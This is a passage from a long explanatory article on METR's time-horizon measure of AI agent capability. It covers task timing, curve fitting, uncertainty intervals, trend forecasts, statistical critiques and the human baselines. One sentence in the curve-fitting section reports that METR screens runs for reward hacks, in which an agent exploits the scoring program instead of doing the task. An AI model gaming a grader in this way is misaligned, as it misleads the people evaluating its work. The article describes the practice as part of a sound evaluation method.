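| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, the agents lose their lead almost immediately, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. If they need $2,500, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon is more than 27 times as long. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 budget, so it must be an extrapolation. The measured speed-ups of 1% and 1.5% do not depend on the human cost, so they are firmer evidence than the horizons.

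The starting point may also have held the agents back. Record 78 included some improvements by AI, so other agents may have already found the easy gains. Starting there probably makes the agents' horizons shorter than they would be on code that only people had improved. METR had first tried a much older record, number 12, but the models had learned about later records in training, so the task would have tested their memory. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. When METR asked about the records after number 78, no model showed any knowledge of them.

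Agents look far cheaper than people on other kinds of work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks at their 50% time horizon. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 completed, for $251, a programming task that METR and Epoch AI thought would take a person between two and 17 weeks. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, that is $12,000 to $102,000 of labour. These figures describe tasks that the agent can complete, whereas the speedrun record can always be improved, and people had already spent two years looking for improvements.

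The speedrun results also apply only to agents working alone. METR expects that people who use agents well could beat either agents or people working alone, but it has not measured this, and its earlier research found that AI help can make people slower. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. By December 2026, stronger models had followed them.

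## METR's time horizon: task length as a measure of ability

RE-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun compare agents with people on a handful of problems. METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025, covers many more tasks. It gives each model a single figure, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time people take is used to measure the length of each task, not as a score for the agent to beat.

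### Timing the tasks

The original 170 tasks come from three collections, all with automatic scoring.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Repair the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write fast low-level programs for graphics chips |

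Kwa and colleagues created the very short tasks to measure models from before 2023. A task of around ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common program. The shortest tasks that could be worthwhile projects on their own take about an hour.

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and Kwa and colleagues paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the baseliner gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. The baseliners made more than 800 attempts and worked for 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks and 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones.

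A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts. If two baseliners finish in one hour and four hours, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours. The geometric mean gives a single slow attempt less influence and suits the later steps, which use the logarithm of human time. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

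Kwa and colleagues did not calculate every human time this way. They set all seven RE-Bench problems at eight hours and used researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks that had no baseline.

### Fitting the curve

Each agent attempted every task about eight times in the original study, and METR now uses six attempts. Every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. To pass a task with a graded score, the agent must reach a set threshold, which for HCAST is the same target the baseliners were trying to reach. METR then searches the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

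Agents succeed less often as human time rises. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates, which is why it can serve as a scale of difficulty for agents. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

predicted success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

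Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with natural logarithms, as σ(b(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). This form makes it easier to see that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

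The agent that repairs the web shop's program passes 90% of the repairs that take a person 20 minutes and 20% of those that take eight hours. The curve through these two points has a horizon h of about 140 minutes and a slope b of about 1.1. It predicts a success rate of 54% on two-hour repairs, close to the agent's actual 60%. With 170 tasks, no curve of this kind goes through every point, so fitting the curve means choosing the h and b that best match all the passes and failures.

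METR also limits the influence of similar tasks. It sorts them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Horizons at other success rates

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes. For a success rate p of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25 = 30 minutes. If b is 0.6, the exponent 1/b is 1.67 and 0.25 to that power is 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

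| Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 98% | 2.4 minutes | 11 seconds |

Both agents have a two-hour horizon, but the one with the flatter curve (b = 0.6) fails more of the short tasks and passes more of the long ones.

In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Later models can have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which implies a slope of just under 0.6. Older models had similar 80% horizons, so The Decoder concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 improves on them mainly at longer tasks.

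The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Its successor does equally well on short tasks and better on long ones. The curve fitted to its results might have a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at 24 minutes. The successor would look less reliable even though it did no worse on any task. METR acknowledges that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

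METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### How wide the intervals are

METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on random samples of its own data. Each round randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and any of them can be drawn several times or not at all. METR refits the curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the horizons from 10,000 rounds form the interval.

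For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Intervals for earlier models typically ran from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. One of the method's main authors wrote in METR's note that they had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain, because errors tend to shift every model's horizon in the same direction. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and a set that happens to contain easy ones lengthens every model's horizon. If every horizon were double its true value, the rate of growth would not change. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. METR says in its note that there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous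 best.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent's results were mixed on only about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, so it did not have an even chance on each one. This affects how much retrying helps. If the agent had an even chance on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. If it has an even chance only on the mixed third, the figure is about 63%, because it always fails another third of the tasks.

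A user also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly or hard to detect. On the fitted curve, an agent with a two-hour horizon reaches that rate on tasks of 2.4 minutes if its slope is 1, and of 11 seconds if its slope is 0.6. Both figures are extrapolations, but they show that the tasks an agent can do dependably may be far shorter than its 50% horizon.

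The time horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR tested. A typical multi-hour task of this kind is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

For similar reasons, METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people, have goals that a program can't score, and draw on knowledge that low-context workers lack.

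### From two seconds to nearly two hours

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On this chart, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes soon afterwards. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

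METR reports that an exponential trend matched the 2019–2025 data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It did not use a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. This suggests that newer models had become better at changing course after a mistake. Although o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, the two samples contain different tasks, since o1 could already do many of those that GPT-4 failed. The higher count therefore does not suggest that newer models had become more likely to give up on a given task.

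### A faster trend in version 1.1

In the nine months after the paper, the longest horizon grew about sixfold, a doubling every three and a half months. METR was running short of tasks hard enough for the newest models. In early 2026 it released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also moved its tests to software from the UK AI Security Institute.

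METR re-estimated 14 models. Four of them show how the changes affected the trend.

| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

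Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Since 2019 as a whole, it stayed at about 196 days, but this calculation still uses the original estimates for the oldest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks.

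Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Getting from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, that would take about three years and eight months, but at 131 days it would take about two years and four months.

The longer tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

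### The sixteen-hour limit

In April 2026, Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, set out how far the horizon had come:

| Model | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The last step, from 3 to 12 hours in six months, implies a doubling every three months, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's three hours are correct, the lower limit implies a doubling every eight months and the upper limit a doubling every six weeks. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

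The interval is so wide because fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but not where its success rate drops below one half. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, reports that the set had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

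On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had exhausted the tasks only by the lenient standard of 50% success, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range of the tasks. But METR calculates it from the same two-number curve as the 50% horizon, so uncertainty about the longest tasks affects it too. A more flexible curve could reduce this effect, though METR has said that it has too few tasks to fit one with many more adjustable numbers.

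METR had already concluded that it needed much longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizon took contractors eight hours or less.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

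Newsroom America gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to version 1.1's 131 days for models since 2023 and much shorter than the original paper's seven months.

Using estimated times extends the scale, but any error in them distorts the newest models' horizons. Suppose METR estimates that a group of tasks would take a person 60 hours when they would really take 40. An agent that passes half of them would get a horizon of 60 hours instead of 40. Older models' horizons would barely change, because those models fail nearly all such tasks, so the error would look like faster progress. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had raised this concern about the acceleration in 2025, when most of the longer tasks already lacked timed baselines.

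Some longer figures in circulation do not come from METR's tasks. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the time horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this range from Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities rather than measuring it directly.

### The case for the measure

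The horizon's great advantage is that people outside the field can understand its unit, since "an hour of a contractor's work" at least suggests a kind of job. This has helped make METR's chart popular well beyond AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying it closely and AI companies competing for the longest horizon. The unit's simplicity also makes the number easy to misread, as METR's long list of clarifications shows.

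The measure also puts very different generations of models on one scale. No single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Kwa and colleagues combined three (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*).

However, equal steps on this scale are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost as METR's method assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In version 1.1, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has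 one of 60 minutes, so much of the growth between them falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Fithian found progress easiest.

The strongest evidence for the measure is its steady long-run trend, which holds even if individual figures contain large errors. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests, or just under two years later at seven months per doubling. Random errors in the human times also matter little, because the tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

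Even critics of the chart acknowledge how much forecasters rely on it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Longer forecasts depend heavily on how the trend continues. Growth might speed up, since an AI that could do everything people can do would arguably have an infinite horizon. According to METR's note, different assumptions about this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050. The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. A person on a three-year project works with colleagues and gets feedback from a manager, but none of METR's tasks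 involved an exchange with a human. The tasks therefore don't settle whether a three-year horizon would describe an AI that works with a manager's usual guidance or one that needs no guidance.

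## How the analysis moves one estimate: Claude Opus 4.6

On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it corrected an error in its calculation, and the figure fell to 12 hours. In a note on METR's modelling choices that March, the statistician Alexander Barry then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results, and most of them made the horizon even shorter.

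| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| Error corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Each of the last three figures comes from a single change to the corrected analysis, so the reductions do not add up.

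### A penalty on steep curves

Until 3 March, METR's program chose the horizon and slope by scoring how well they matched an agent's results, then subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty made every curve slightly flatter than the data justified.

A flatter curve lengthens the horizon of a strong agent. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon, so they fix its curve at a point well above 50% success, and a flatter curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length. Most tasks are too long for a weak agent, so they fix its curve at a point below 50%, and flattening the curve shortens the horizon. The correction made the curves steeper, so it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. It also raised 80%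 horizons.

### How a better performance shortens the horizon

METR next changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than its real ones, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, although real agents occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises a failure three times as much where the curve predicted 99.9% success as where it predicted 90%. A few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the whole curve, including the part for tasks of ten hours or more. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper. The approximate success rates below follow from the 50% and 80% horizons in each case.

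| Human time | Actual results | Short tasks all counted as solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The two curves meet at about five hours. Beyond that, the steeper curve predicts more failures, although the agent's results on long tasks are the same in both cases. METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the right-hand end of the curve. Only the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell substantially in this test, probably because it was closest to that limit.

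One remedy is to give every model the same slope. Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The shared slope predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over eight hours. This is a good reason to think 12 hours is too high.

### The effect of a few public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench problems that remain in version 1.1. Developers could have trained their models on the public tasks, so METR also calculated horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%.

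Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at four of the problems, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% of its attempts at one and every attempt at the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the problems. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. If so, its passes were genuine, and the 12-hour figure depends on how many optimisation problems METR happened to include.

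### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

The 95% interval for the corrected estimate, 5 to 66 hours, contains every figure in the first table. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Opus 4.6 fails few tasks, and some of the random selections of tasks used to calculate the interval include hardly any of those failures. The fitted curve then reaches 50% only at a length far beyond that of the longest task. Other selections include the hard tasks several times, which shortens the horizon, but the agent's many successes on tasks of a few hours limit how short it can get. As a result, the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower limit.

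The flat slope makes this worse. On the 12-hour curve, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 55% would move the horizon to almost 17 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20 hours.

Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

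### What a tenfold gain means

Fithian and Drew Nguyen are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. In their October 2026 analysis, they replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a spline, which is a smooth curve. They used the same spline for all the models, so it describes how hard tasks of each length are for AI in general. Barry had also tried splines, with a separate one for each model, but they did not predict better than the shared slope.

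Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on families of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If a 15-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 4-minute one, an agent that passes half of the 4-minute tasks needs only a slight improvement to pass half of the 15-minute ones, which almost quadruples its horizon. Going from 4 hours to 15 hours takes a much larger improvement, but METR's chart shows both gains as the same distance.

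The flat stretch mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line give nearly the same results, so the horizon of Opus 4.6 hardly changes. But the spline could bend again at task lengths METR had not yet tested. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, so a doubling from 50 to 100 hours could be unusually easy or hard.

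The analysis also gives each model an ability score, a single number based on its results across all the tasks. The units are arbitrary, so Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the scale to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, a closer match than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own spline achieved.

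The match is close because a model's ability score depends on tasks of every length, from seconds to 30 hours, and the straight line is nearly right over most of that range. The flat stretch matters only when someone converts ability into minutes. METR's plot is therefore a good guide to the gaps in ability between models, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

### The 50% threshold and the missing 99% horizon

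Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a chart that requires only 50% success does not address it. Without measurements at 95% or 99%, he argues, nobody knows how progress at those levels will continue. Unreliability matters less to a programmer who reviews every result and discards the bad ones than to a company that sends an agent's work straight to customers.

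METR says it lacks the tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Many of the tasks it would need to add would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weak evidence, since both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

Such a curve reveals little about high reliability, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. Its actual results imply a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. If it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve would give about four minutes, 12 times as long. Marcus is right that the chart does not measure reliability, and extending METR's existing curves to 99% would not measure it either.

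### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that even the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent passes an easy one-hour task 98% of the time, an average one 80% and a hard one 20%. Its success rate is 80% on the task of average difficulty but only 66% over all three, so it would need shorter tasks to average 80%.

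Moss estimated how widely difficulty varies and calculated both kinds of horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random. METR's original figure was 15 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's method, replied that METR's curve already includes the variation in difficulty because it is fitted to every attempt at the one-hour tasks, easy and hard. He argued that the curve therefore comes closer to the success rate on a randomly chosen task. Moss conceded that METR's figure does not describe a task of average difficulty, but doubted that it describes a random one either.

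Barry had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss had overestimated the variation by including tasks whose human times were only estimates, because errors in those times look like differences in difficulty. The tenfold claim is therefore doubtful, but two similar analyses of METR's data moved the 80% horizons in opposite directions, which shows how uncertain these horizons are.

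Moss also claims that four growth curves fit the version 1.1 results about equally well but give very different forecasts for the 50% horizon.

| Growth curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, with growth speeding up | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

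Kwa objected that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that a steady exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still found that the curves fitted about equally well. The forecast dates for a one-month time horizon differ by less than a year unless growth levels off, so the choice of curve matters most for the distant future. Moss also treated the human completion times as exact, which makes all the forecasts look more certain than they are.

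### The half-life of an agent

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical problems, treats the curve as a convenient summary rather than an account of how a model's reasoning fails.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a failure at any step ruins the whole task. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time, success declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

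success rate = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon, now also its half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its half-life and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. This curve needs only one adjustable number for each agent, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, which needs two.

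People did not follow the same pattern. They passed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the higher rate could come from combining the results of people with different abilities.

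In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve, in which the risk can change as the task goes on:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life. If k is below 1, the risk of failure seems to fall as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part is more likely to finish. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a value of about 0.37. Larger models were no closer to the human value than smaller ones.

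In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant half-life. The change matters most for very short and very long tasks. With a constant half-life of two hours, an agent has a 99% horizon of just under two minutes and passes 6% of eight-hour tasks. If k is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is still two hours, the 99% horizon is six seconds and the agent passes 20% of eight-hour tasks.

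Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, and each was the better fit for seven models. But Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter with Hamilton's curve than with METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would require more than 10,000 tasks.

### Why the curve cannot show how risk changes

Ord's 2025 paper mentioned in a footnote that combining easy and hard tasks could make a constant risk look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard half of its tasks and eight hours on the easy half. It passes 58% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were the same for all tasks, the agent would pass 34% of two-hour tasks (0.58 × 0.58), but it passes 45%. The risk appears to fall with time, although it is constant within every task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so its successes on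 longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones.

In METR's data, an agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of agent-task pairs, the agent either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. If success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, that figure would be about 60%.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the footnote's point in November. If the slope b of METR's curve is 1 or less, a suitable mixture of tasks with constant risk produces exactly the same curve, and so does a suitable mixture of tasks with rising risk. If b is below 1, the risk could also fall within each task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same success rate at every length. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter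 of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three explanations. Hamilton's values below 1 therefore don't show that risk falls during a task, which was Ord's reason for changing his mind.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the risk changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing an equally demanding two-hour task once. If the risk rises, the two-hour task is harder because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the original version of the data, the evidence pointed to rising risk. This held even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, so that a shared technical fault could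 not make them look alike.

The result is less secure in version 1.1. When Zhao used all its tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk, but none did when he used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data.

Even a reliable finding of rising risk would have two possible explanations. Agents may make errors that accumulate as they work, or the difficulty of a task for AI may grow faster than the time it takes a person. METR's data can't distinguish between them because each task has only one length. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on the first part of a task, then on a longer part, then on the whole task. Zhao also suggests inserting errors deliberately to see whether the agents recover.

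## When people fail the tasks too: the human side of the time horizon

All of these curves measure task length by how long people take. That scale comes from a fairly small group of baseliners, who failed almost half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. An agent's horizon therefore depends partly on why these people failed and on how METR turned their successes into human times.

### Who the baseliners were

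HCAST supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, reports that 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, about four each. According to Witkin, METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating.

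METR timed its own employees on the very short tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote 71 of these tasks and dropped five because more than one person had failed them. This helps explain why people passed 95% of their attempts at the remaining 66.

The HCAST baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person also received their full rate for that time. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slow work. The table shows what a baseliner on $80 an hour would earn on a task that takes people two hours on average.

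| Outcome | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 90 minutes, faster than everyone else | $360 | $240 |
| Succeeds in 2 hours | $240 | $120 |
| Succeeds in 3 hours | $320 | $107 |
| Gives up after 30 minutes | $40 | $80 |

Someone who can't be the fastest earns more in total by taking three hours instead of two, but the extra hour brings in only $80, and they could average $120 an hour by completing another task. As long as METR has more tasks to offer, the scheme gives people little reason to work slowly and a strong reason to abandon a task when they get stuck. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

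People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks, or 51%. An appendix to the paper gives about 460 attempts for the same number of successes, which would raise the success rate to 62%. On the longer tasks, the rate was often below half. Some people lacked the expertise, and others stopped for no clear reason on tasks that seemed within their ability.

If METR fitted a curve to the baseliners' results as it does for an AI model, their 50% time horizon would be about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme makes this figure artificially low.

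In recordings of 50 attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore contain less than three minutes of actual work.

### Leaving out the failures

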